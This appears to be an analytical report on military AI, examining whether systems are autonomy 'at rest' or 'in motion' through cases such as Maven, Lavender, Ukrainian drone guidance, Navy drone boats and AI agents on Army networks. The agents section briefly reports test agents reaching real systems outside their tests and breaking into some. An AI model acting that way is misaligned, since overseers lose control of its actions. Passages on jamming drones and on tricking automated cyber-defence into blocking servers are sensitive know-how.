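Missing and wrong records affect all three uses. If a mechanic notes that a gearbox was replaced but not whether it was faulty, developers may label a routine replacement as a failure. Maintenance staff at one site told GAO that documenting predictive work separately took time away from more urgent repairs, so busy crews have a reason to skip the notes that would improve the model. The Navy chose Arleigh Burke destroyers for its ship trials because their historical data were more reliable than those of other vessels, so the model may do worse on ships with poorer records.

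Records that were correct when written can also go out of date. If the Army changes a rule on waivers and nobody updates the recruiters' assistant, it may quote the old rule accurately and give bad advice. Running the assistant again does not help, because it uses the same file. Gemini on GenAI.mil can also draw on stored data, in the form of saved copies of Google search results. BGR reports that the department presented this as protection against invented answers, but some service members who used it feared that the saved results could corrupt the output.

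An AI system can also reveal sensitive information when every record is correct. Garrett Lee, who sells security products to governments for Broadcom, described a hypothetical case to MeriTalk. A military organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness figures and deployment information, and protects each set properly. Someone then asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer could be a list of vulnerable units that an enemy would want, even though no single file contained it.

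Lee has a commercial interest in the problem, but the reasoning is sound. The Board's plan for seized media included removing sensitive details quickly so that allies and private companies could receive the results. Lee's reasoning complicates that plan because clearing each document separately does not show what someone could infer from all of them together. The organisation would also have to classify and protect the answers.

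The most serious reported failure involved a Chinese ship. CNN reported in September 2026 that US forces had come close to boarding it in the Middle East earlier that year. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

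Military aircraft were already in the air when commanders called off the operation because officials had discovered the mistake, according to The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. The account is plausible but not yet established. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used, and whether it misread the manifest or invented the detail.

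If the account is accurate, the chatbot had no physical presence and no power to act, and people made every decision between its answer and the aircraft's takeoff. They had time to check the cargo, but nobody did until the operation had begun. The second use of AI probably made checking harder. A standard report looks the same whether its claims come from a document or a chatbot, which may be why readers accepted this one. If the report had linked its claim about the cargo to the relevant line of the manifest, any officer who received it could have compared the two before the aircraft took off.

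## Systems that sense, decide and move

Moving machines work on live data in a closed loop and usually have direct physical effects, so they have little time to recover from a mistake. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 1.2 kilometres in a minute, whereas software analysing a captured phone can take another minute without anything on the phone changing. How much a moving machine must do alone depends mostly on its radio link to an operator and its access to satellite navigation such as GPS.

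### The cycle without outside help

A moving machine repeatedly senses its surroundings, estimates its own position, chooses an action and moves. An enemy can disrupt this cycle by jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, or by spoofing, which supplies a false signal. Underwater vehicles lose radio signals even without an enemy, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater.

| Step | With a link and GPS | Without them |
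|---|---|---|
| Sense | The machine sends video to a pilot, who recognises what is in it | Onboard software must find and classify objects |
| Estimate position | A receiver calculates the position from satellite signals | The machine must use motion sensors, cameras or a stored map |
| Choose an action | The pilot sends commands | The machine must follow a fallback rule or choose for itself |
| Move | An onboard controller carries out the command | The controller works as before, but nobody can stop it |

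Moving changes least, because a small drone's flight controller already runs on board. Estimating position is much harder. In inertial navigation, a machine works out how far it has travelled by adding up measurements of its own acceleration, but the errors grow quickly. If the sensor reads too high by a constant amount *b*, the position is wrong by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

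A camera can correct this drift by matching the ground to stored satellite images. This works best at high altitude, because low-flying drones have no comparable images to match, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former Army aviation officer. Cameras also struggle in poor visibility and in surroundings that change quickly, so the best systems combine several kinds of sensor.

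In *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, Goncharuk (2025) considers the objection that AI-guided drones would fail over the Pacific, where there is no terrain to navigate by, or in fog and heavy rain. Goncharuk, who runs a company that develops autonomous systems, replies that jamming and a shortage of pilots make autonomy essential. Those are good reasons to want autonomy, but they don't explain how a drone would use a camera to find its position over open water.

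When a ground vehicle loses its link, the simplest fallback is to stop, which an aeroplane cannot do in flight. But stopping may be the wrong choice even on the ground. According to Goncharuk, nearly 47 percent of missions by Ukrainian ground robots have involved delivering supplies or evacuating wounded soldiers, and people still steer most of these robots remotely. A robot that loses its link or GPS on the way back may stop and leave a wounded soldier under fire.

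### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme to test AI in dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). DARPA calls the programs that flew the jet "agents", but they are not language-model agents, which is what the word usually means now.

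Developers first trained the programs in simulation. The X-62A then made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News (2024). After the first of these flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

Engineers used the flights to correct the software. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that they updated the flight control laws each night and flew the new version the next morning. Defense News reports that the team sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

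That is an average of about 4,800 lines per flight across the 21 flights, so a good flight was only partial evidence about the version that flew next. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in autonomous vehicles, where fixing one problem often creates another. In one case, training on crash data produced evasive manoeuvres so aggressive that they caused more crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's built-in safety trip system with letting the team update a program and fly it again within hours.

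In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes an officer at the school who said the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in about 1.1 seconds. Two safety pilots stayed in the X-62A's cockpit, but a second is very little time to notice a mistake and take over, which is one reason engineers also develop automatic collision avoidance.

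DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, told Defense News that the purpose was to show that the team could safely test AI in air combat. The flights support that claim, but they don't show that AI is the better fighter pilot, because officials declined to say how often the X-62A won.

The flights also reveal little about the sensing step. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries or missions beyond air combat. The program presumably received its opponent's position over a data link instead of from a radar or camera on the jet, and an enemy in a war would not send its position.

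Flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* summary. Two related programmes, VENOM and AIR, may fill some of the gaps. VENOM is meant to use F-16s in their normal operational configuration as test aircraft, and AIR is meant to study combat among several aircraft whose software has incomplete and uncertain information. The test pilot's paper argues that relying on one specially modified jet is too slow and expensive to prepare for the more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft the Air Force plans to acquire.

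### AI guidance on Ukrainian drones

Most drones in the war in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. The pilot's radio signal is weakest near the target, because the drone is far from the pilot and low enough for hills or buildings to block the signal. A jammer protecting the target is also strongest there, so the link is most likely to fail shortly before impact.

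Terminal guidance automates only a drone's final approach to its target. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and selects it on the screen. Software then follows the selected object from one camera image to the next and steers the drone towards it, even if the link to the pilot fails. Some drones also have automatic target recognition, which identifies and classifies possible targets, but a drone that picked its own target would raise much harder questions under the rules on autonomous weapons.

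Once the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. If the software confuses the selected truck with the one beside it, the drone turns towards the wrong truck and the right one may leave the camera's view, so one error can lead to another. Steckler reports that computer vision detects predefined types of military equipment and personnel reasonably well. Distinctions that depend on context, such as whether a vehicle is already a wreck or a person is a civilian, are harder.

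Both armies also try to deceive each other's sensors with inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens, and cloaks that hide body heat. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

The main evidence on hit rates comes from a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. According to Steckler's summary, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Steckler does not say how many flights these figures cover, or whether drones with and without the software faced similar targets and jamming. If units give guided drones to their best pilots, for example, part of the improvement is due to the pilots. A drone that reaches its target may also fail to destroy it, and Steckler notes that precision remains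 low.

Anduril, a US defence company, offers some support for the lower figure. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports the company's claim that jamming early in the war left many drones with hit rates of only 10–15 percent. Anduril is not an independent source, since it was explaining why its own drones had struggled, and its claim does not confirm the 70–80 percent figure. A convincing test would have similar crews attack similar targets with and without the guidance software.

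The software could be worth buying even if its true effect is much smaller. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $300 per drone. If a drone without the module costs $500 (an invented price) and 15 percent of such drones reach their targets, the cost per drone that gets there is about $3,300. A drone with the module would cost $800, so the module would lower that figure if more than 24 percent of guided drones reached their targets.

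Anduril's early experience shows how jamming can defeat a drone that worked elsewhere. DroneXL (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that the company sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022. Four people told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how the terrain and Russian GPS jamming would affect the drones. A spokesperson replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. Anduril later redesigned the drone and says the new version met performance standards in the US government's electronic warfare tests.

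### Size, weight, power and computing

Following an object that a pilot has already selected is a limited task. Finding and classifying objects without a pilot takes more computing, and the drone has to carry the computer, the sensors and the battery. Suppose a small drone needs 200 watts to hover and can do so for 20 minutes. A computer that draws another 20 watts would cut this to about 18 minutes, even before its weight is taken into account. (These numbers are invented too.)

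Steckler writes that the best object detectors on edge devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. An edge device, such as a drone's onboard computer, processes data near the sensor that collects them. The figure appears to come from *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), a review of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. But the review compares smaller and larger detectors on MS COCO, a standard set of photographs of everyday scenes, and does not compare drones in the field with machines in a laboratory.

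The table gives the review's results for four sizes of YOLO26. The times are for an ordinary processor, and the last column shows how far a drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel while the detector analysed one image.

| Version | Score | Time per image | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 39.8 | 39 milliseconds | 0.8 m |
| Small | 47.2 | 87 milliseconds | 1.7 m |
| Medium | 51.5 | 220 milliseconds | 4.4 m |
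| Large | 53.0–53.4 | 286 milliseconds | 5.7 m |

The nano version scores about 25 percent lower than the large one. It scores 30 percent lower than the best non-YOLO detector in the review, which reaches 56.5, and Steckler may have had that comparison in mind. A September 2026 revision of the review, a month after Steckler's paper, adds preliminary results for YOLO27. The smallest version again scores 30 percent lower than the largest, at 42.3 against 60.4. Both improved on YOLO26, but the largest improved more.

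So 30 percent is a fair summary of the largest gaps on this benchmark, but it doesn't mean a drone will miss 30 percent more tanks. The score, called mean average precision, measures how well a detector finds objects, labels them correctly and draws a tight box around each. The test divides the area a predicted box shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover, then compares the result with ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

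Suppose an object fills a square 100 pixels wide, and the detector draws a box of the right size 10 pixels too far to the left. The square and the box share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, a ratio of 0.82. The box passes seven of the ten thresholds. The three failures lower the detector's score, although a drone could probably steer by the box without difficulty.

The benchmark can also overstate how well a detector would work in a war. Sapkota and Karkee warn that accuracy can drop substantially in unfamiliar weather, light or terrain, or with a different sensor. Smoke and camouflage would probably make this distribution shift worse.

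Better hardware would ease the trade-off. A data-centre graphics processor runs the large version of YOLO26 in only 6.5 milliseconds per image, but a small expendable drone cannot carry the processor and its power supply. Steckler reports that both Russian and Ukrainian drones have used Nvidia's Jetson, a line of compact computers for this kind of work, and that these computers are improving.

Models that combine images with language-based reasoning might help a drone interpret an unfamiliar scene, but they are still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations, and they reach decisions far too slowly for battle. Waymo still uses remote operators to guide its driverless taxis through difficult situations, even though the taxis have room for large sensors and batteries and stay on validated roads.

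### The drone boats that stopped

Software faults can disable drone boats, even though a boat can usually carry a bigger computer than a small drone. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported in November that the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that May when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. According to an extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, the idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels. Military personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

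It is less clear how many boats stopped. The Navy was trying to launch thirty. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same article, over a dozen idled. Anduril, which made the boats' Lattice software, acknowledged that several needed a tow.

Four sailors complained in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

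Anduril replied that a software fault was the cause and had been fixed before testing resumed. According to Chomsky, the company argued that large exercises are the right place to discover such problems because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. Anduril blamed competitors for the stories, and its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that this is "what happens when you disrupt an industry". The company also called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests.

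Anduril has a point about testing, since it is much better to find a fault in an exercise than in a battle. But that does not address the sailors' complaint, which was partly about the guidance the company gave them.

The reported fault was in how the boats handled their inputs, so the incident provides little evidence about how well they could sense their surroundings or navigate. It does show the risk of giving a whole fleet the same software, since a single fault can stop every boat. If each of 30 boats instead had an independent 1 percent chance of stopping on a given day, a dozen would almost never stop on the same day.

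Idling was probably a deliberate fallback, since the boats did it automatically. It makes sense for a boat alone in empty water, but a stationary boat is an obstacle to other vessels nearby. In August 2025, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled unexpectedly in a separate test off California in July. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat from another manufacturer hit the first one's side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water.

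Drone boats also have trouble recognising what is around them. Austin Gray, an executive at the drone-boat company Blue Water Autonomy, told Steckler that uncrewed ships still cannot detect whales or pods of dolphins as well as people can, because developers have too few recordings to train the systems on.

In the summer of 2025, Navy engineers tracked a drone boat called Lightfish on its way from South Carolina across the Atlantic. The Department of War quotes a team member as saying the objective was to prove they could command and control it all the way across. A supervised crossing tests the boat's endurance and its link to shore, but shows less about what the boat would do if the link failed.

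### How many drones still have a pilot

Steckler describes the vast majority of uncrewed systems in the war in Ukraine as far from autonomous, but gives no exact share. All of them still need at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. The Defense Science Board said in 2016 that people operated most US military robots by remote control, so the reliance on human operators has changed less over the past decade than publicity about autonomous drones suggests.

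Goncharuk claims that Russia and China are already building machines that need no GPS, data links or even instructions, but does not name one. Goncharuk also defines autonomy more strictly than the Board does, requiring a machine to complete an entire mission without human instructions or outside data. A drone that plans its own route but uses GPS could be autonomous under the Board's definition but not under Goncharuk's.

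Steckler reported in August 2026 that some Ukrainian drones can now navigate without GPS, and that drones from companies owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, have flown thousands of missions with similar AI features. But automatic target recognition, terminal guidance and backup navigation have existed in American weapons for decades. Steckler thinks the biggest change is that these technologies are now cheap enough to use on a large scale.

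The next step would be for one pilot to control many drones. This would ease the shortage of pilots, who according to Goncharuk need at least three months of basic training. Swarms of coordinating drones could make it possible, but Steckler calls the technology immature and notes that swarms have their own vulnerabilities to jamming. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated".

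Many units protect the pilot's link instead. A growing number of drones in Ukraine are connected to the pilot by a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. One such drone, made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall with a British partner, won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, which had more than $1 billion in contracts at stake. It scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The competition also scored ease of use and speed of production, so the result does not prove that a cable works better than onboard guidance in combat.

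## Systems that fit neither category

Predictive maintenance software and guided drones are fairly easy to classify because most of their properties fit their labels. Targeting software, fixed surveillance towers and programs that defend computer networks are harder to classify because some of their properties fit "at rest" and others fit "in motion".

The Defense Science Board could reply that it offered the division only "in broad terms". A rough division can be useful even if some systems don't fit it, just as it is useful to tell trucks from boats even though some trucks are amphibious. Systems that don't fit are a serious objection only if they are common or important, or if the label would lead someone to treat them wrongly.

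The table scores five systems on the four properties. The scores are judgements based on public descriptions, and the Israeli army disputes the description of Lavender.

| System | Input | Loop | Effect | Time before the output takes effect | Board's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (US targeting software) | Live and stored | Closed, through people | Advice, which may lead to a strike | Minutes to days | At rest |
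| Lavender (Israeli targeting software), as the press described it | Mostly stored | Mostly open | Advice, which may lead to a strike | Disputed | At rest |
| US border surveillance towers | Live | Closed, because the camera turns | Advice | Minutes or more | Unclear |
| The Board's automated cyber-response | Live | Closed | Direct, but seldom physical | A second or less | At rest |
| Agent Network (AI agents for US commanders) | Live and stored | Closed, because agents choose what to read | Advice | Up to the commander | At rest |

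### How Project Maven grew

In the 2010s, US drones filmed far more video than anyone could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives the example of five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. The Pentagon responded in April 2017 with Project Maven, the subject of a history by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The project's public aim was only to have software pick out objects in the video.

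The first version went to Somalia at the end of that year and worked badly. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said that the software examined each video frame separately, so a label appeared when the software recognised an object in one frame and vanished when it missed the object in the next. The operators disconnected the software, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

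A Maven contractor then helped them find better uses for it. During one live raid, it spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no human analyst had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

By 2018, Maven was also analysing text, photographs and security-camera footage. Google, an early contractor, did not renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the display that became the Maven Smart System, which puts information from many sources on one digital map.

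The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Corps used it to send the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, which the Corps called "points of interest". Kraus reports that the Corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

Maven Smart System is now in general use, with more than 100,000 personnel using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A licence of October 1, 2026 opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

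### What Maven takes in and puts out

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected the system to 179 data sources in 2024. The types of data include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, an attack goes roughly as follows:

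1. An image-recognition model finds a possible target in live video and draws a yellow box around it.
2. A user checks the label and selects the target.
3. The software lists the weapons available nearby and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user chooses one and orders the strike.
5. Drones or satellites film the result, which appears on the same screen.

Palantir later added a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Users can ask it questions in ordinary language, and it can look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections. The system can also summarise intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The language model speeds up the work that follows detection, but it does not find targets in the video, as Manson explains to Bateman.

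The Maven Smart System works on both live and stored data. It is a decision-support system, because a person still orders the strike. Its output affects its later input through people, who order strikes that change what the drones film next. The time available depends on the target, since a bunker will still be there tomorrow but a missile launcher on a truck may leave within minutes.

People do less of the work than they used to. Manson told Hendrix that people took part at six points in the military's own decision cycle. In 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and a person was becoming a supervisor at another. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

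The same interview shows that the Board's terms, or something close to them, reached the Pentagon's leadership. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence who approved Project Maven, described two forms of autonomy to Manson, "at rest" and "on the move". Manson's example of the first is the Maven Smart System. But according to Kraus, General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Maven has no body but the Army uses it to choose what to destroy.

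### Targets processed and targets struck

Steckler writes that image recognition raised Maven's rate from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures often appear as evidence of Maven's speed. He attributes them to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and runs part of Project Maven.

CSIS describes the same gains as a tenfold increase followed by a fivefold one, and says the official spoke anonymously in Manson's book. GZERO Media (2026) attributes the figures of 1,000 and 5,000 to Manson. These accounts probably all go back to one unnamed person, which would mean they don't independently confirm each other.

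The figures also refer to how many targets the system could process, not how many the US military struck. It is unclear what counts as processing a target. The total might count the same launcher twice if it appeared on two different days, or include a building that an analyst examined and rejected.

The number of targets struck has better sources. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites an April 8, 2026 White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the campaign. Breaking Defense reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, used the same total at a conference. Both sources are part of the US government, but they spoke on the record.

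That is an average of about 340 targets a day, which fits an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. If Maven could really process 5,000 targets a day, it could have processed 190,000 in 38 days, and the military struck about 7 percent of that number. Something other than Maven's processing speed must have limited the strikes, such as aircraft, munitions, legal review or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

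US forces struck at a higher pace at the start, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That comparison is doubtful, because planners can spend months preparing a list of fixed targets before a war begins, with or without AI. Manson told Hendrix that AI was not necessarily the reason for the first day's total.

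Stanley said the operation "leveraged" Maven to conduct its strikes, but this does not mean Maven found all 13,000 targets. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed.

An earlier exercise shows more clearly what the software changes. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller gain in efficiency would let a headquarters consider far more targets.

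On the first day in Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, reportedly because of outdated intelligence, according to Breaking Defense. The Arms Control Association says that most of the dead were students and cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible.

None of these accounts shows that Maven selected the school. But if an old record led to the strike, the error was the same kind the Army recruiters' assistant would make by relying on an outdated rule, except that a recruiter can correct a bad answer about a waiver and nobody could undo the strike.

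Under the Board's definition, Maven is clearly a system at rest because it operates in software, but people may draw the wrong conclusion from that label. If an official required less testing for systems at rest, on the assumption that they only give advice, the lower standard would apply to software that helped plan a bombing campaign. Maven is not a rare exception, since more than 100,000 people use it.

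One episode does support the Board's view that physical presence makes a difference. Maven's image-recognition software had new problems when the Pentagon tried to put it on drones to identify Chinese warships. It recognised destroyers in video demonstrations, but Manson told Hendrix that spray on a small boat's lens sometimes made it lose track of a vessel, and that engineers had trouble installing it on drones from different manufacturers.

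### Lavender

The public first learned of Lavender in April 2024, from an article by Yuval Abraham in two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, alleged that the system had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to either group's military wing.

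The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that the software was right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that analysts often did little to check a name.

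The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure an attack would comply with international law.

In both accounts, Lavender contains intelligence about suspected militants and analysts use it. The accounts differ on whether it scores people and how carefully the analysts check its results. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in wars, cites an Israeli announcement of 11,000 targets struck in Gaza in 23 days, or about 478 a day. That is faster than the US average in Iran, but the pace of the bombing does not settle either question, because it does not show how many of the targets came from Lavender.

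If the officers are right, Lavender's output is also harder to check than most of Maven's. An analyst who doubts that a yellow box contains a truck can look at the video again. Membership of an armed group is usually not visible in a picture, so an analyst has to examine the records behind the score, and those records may contain the same mistake that made the score wrong.

Lavender's input and lack of a physical body fit the phrase "at rest" better than Maven's mix of live and stored data. Yet according to the officers, Lavender contributed to many deaths. The label is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a mistake can do, even when a system resembles the Board's own examples of planning and advisory software. This doesn't make the Board's definition wrong, since the Board never claimed that systems at rest were harmless.

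### Towers on the US border

US Customs and Border Protection made its Autonomous Surveillance Towers a permanent programme in July 2020 and planned to have 200 by fiscal year 2022. Each tower scans its surroundings with radar. When the radar detects movement, the tower turns a camera towards it, and image-recognition software classifies whether the object is of interest, such as a person or a vehicle. The tower then alerts Border Patrol agents and keeps tracking the object while they decide what to do.

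The Board's definition does not make clear whether a tower counts as autonomy in motion. The tower stays in place, but it seems to qualify because it has a presence in the physical world and a motor that turns its camera. On that reading, a server would also qualify, since it is a physical object with fans that turn. The Board presumably meant something more by "presence", as its examples are robots and vehicles. If the test is whether a machine can travel or handle objects, the tower is autonomy at rest.

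The four properties describe this system better than either category does. It takes live input and produces advice. Agents usually have at least a few minutes to respond, because a person on foot covers only about 80 metres a minute. The loop is closed because the software directs the camera. People also learn where the towers are and walk around them, which changes what the radar records later.

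A stationary tower avoids several of the problems that cause small drones to fail, because its position is always known, it does not have to carry its own weight, and its sensors cover the same terrain every day. It still has to cope with fog, dust and changes of season. If the agency moves the tower to another stretch of the border, the new location causes another distribution shift.

Anduril makes the towers, which run on Lattice, as do the drone boats that stopped during the Navy exercise. A company can therefore sell related software for machines in both of the Board's categories. A fault in the shared software could affect both kinds of machine, but a fault in the boats' steering would not affect the towers.

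A distinction drawn only "in broad terms" can allow for a border tower that is hard to classify, and the label matters little as long as the tower only sends alerts. Some fixed machines are more dangerous. The Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, fires its missiles from a stationary launcher. A reader who took "motion" to mean that a machine has to travel to be dangerous would overlook it.

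### Cyber-defence software

The Board's proposed automated cyber-response is a more serious problem for the distinction, because the Board's definition classes it as "at rest" even though it has almost all the properties that "in motion" suggests. It would work on live traffic in a closed loop, since an attacker who finds one route blocked will try another, and the program must then deal with the new traffic. Its responses could take effect in less than a second, without anyone's approval.

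Its mistakes can also multiply. Suppose a defensive program has learned to suspect any computer that sends more than 50 connection requests a minute, and it blocks a login server by mistake. The 200 computers that depend on the server keep trying to reach it once a second, or 60 times a minute each. To the program, all of them now look like attackers, so it blocks them as well. One error has disconnected 201 machines. (The numbers are invented, but repeated requests after a failure are a familiar cause of overload on ordinary networks.)

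An intelligent opponent could exploit this by sending traffic that makes a vital server look hostile, so that the program disconnects it. Even if an administrator restores the connections within minutes, that delay can be too long when the network controls the fuel pumps at an air base.

The Board could have foreseen this case, because it proposed the project in the same report as the division. The division can still be defended on the grounds that the Board drew no conclusions about safety from the two labels. It wanted people to be able to tell whether any autonomous system was working reliably and "within its envelope of competence", and it made no exception for software. On that reading, the mistake is to use the division to judge safety, which the Board did not do.

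### AI agents in command and on live networks

The Board's cyber-response would follow a fairly definite sequence. An AI agent has more freedom, because a language model decides which tools to use and in what order. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes three relevant properties of agents: they choose which sources to consult, use tools to act on their surroundings, and can keep information from one session to the next.

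Suppose an officer asks an agent which of two bridges an enemy column will use. The agent opens a drone report that mentions the northern bridge, searches for more about that bridge, and finds several old reports. It never opens the report that places the column near the southern bridge. It recommends watching the northern bridge, saves this conclusion in its memory, and starts from it the next day. The input was stored, but each choice the agent made affected what it read next.

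The same mechanism makes small errors grow in a robot's closed loop. It also makes agents harder to test, because two runs that start with the same question may read different files.

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on June 25, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses will include military decision-making and predictive targeting, and three regional commands are taking part. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. People will keep authority over targeting decisions.

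"Within seconds" describes how fast the software produces options. If the target is a bridge, a commander could still have an hour to consider them, but getting options quickly may create pressure to decide quickly. Checking also takes longer when an agent chooses its own sources, because the commander has to consider what it left out as well as what it found.

US Army Cyber Command is letting AI agents work on its part of the Pentagon's network. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a task force set up in April began with agents in a few roles, such as data engineer, and has since planned an entire cyber protection team of agents. The agents first train and operate in a sandbox, an environment separate from the live network. Human operators check the agents' work on the live network and retrain the agents before their next task.

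Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October 2026 that none of its agents had "strayed to this point". That is somewhat reassuring, but it is the command's own judgement, and the agents have been used for only a few months and in narrow roles. Eubank also expects to loosen the restrictions on the agents as they learn. Elsewhere in 2026, AI agents being tested at commercial laboratories reached real systems outside the tests and broke into some of them.

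For agents, the answers to the four questions depend largely on permissions. An agent that can only read network logs gives advice. If an administrator lets the same agent change firewall rules, it can cut off a computer before anyone objects, although the model, the server and the Board's label haven't changed.

A language model's category can also change with the system that uses it. In 2026 the Pentagon held a prize competition for drone swarms that people control by voice, with a language model turning a spoken order such as "move left" into commands for the drones. Manson told Hendrix that Anthropic entered but was not selected. If Anthropic had won, Claude could have been part of both autonomy at rest, in Maven, and autonomy in motion, in the swarm.

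## What tests on recorded data can and cannot show

The case for stricter treatment of moving systems begins with the claim that tests on recorded data predict the behaviour of these systems less well than the behaviour of software that only reads files. Such tests can also mislead people about that software.

### How a held-out test works

Developers normally test a trained model on held-out data, meaning examples they did not use to train it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing whether AI systems work for their users in realistic conditions, which is called operational testing. It calls for four separate sets of data.

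Suppose the Navy wants software that decides whether an aerial photograph contains a small boat. With invented numbers, the test could go as follows:

1. People collect 10,000 photographs and label each one "boat" or "no boat".
2. Developers train the model on 7,000 of them, the training set.
3. They use another 1,000, the validation set, to compare settings such as how long to train.
4. When training is over, developers and testers measure the finished model on a test set of 1,000, which both groups can see.
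5. Testers run the model on an independent test set of 1,000, which the developers never receive. It includes unfamiliar conditions and some faulty inputs.
6. The testers compare the model's answers with the labels and calculate a score.

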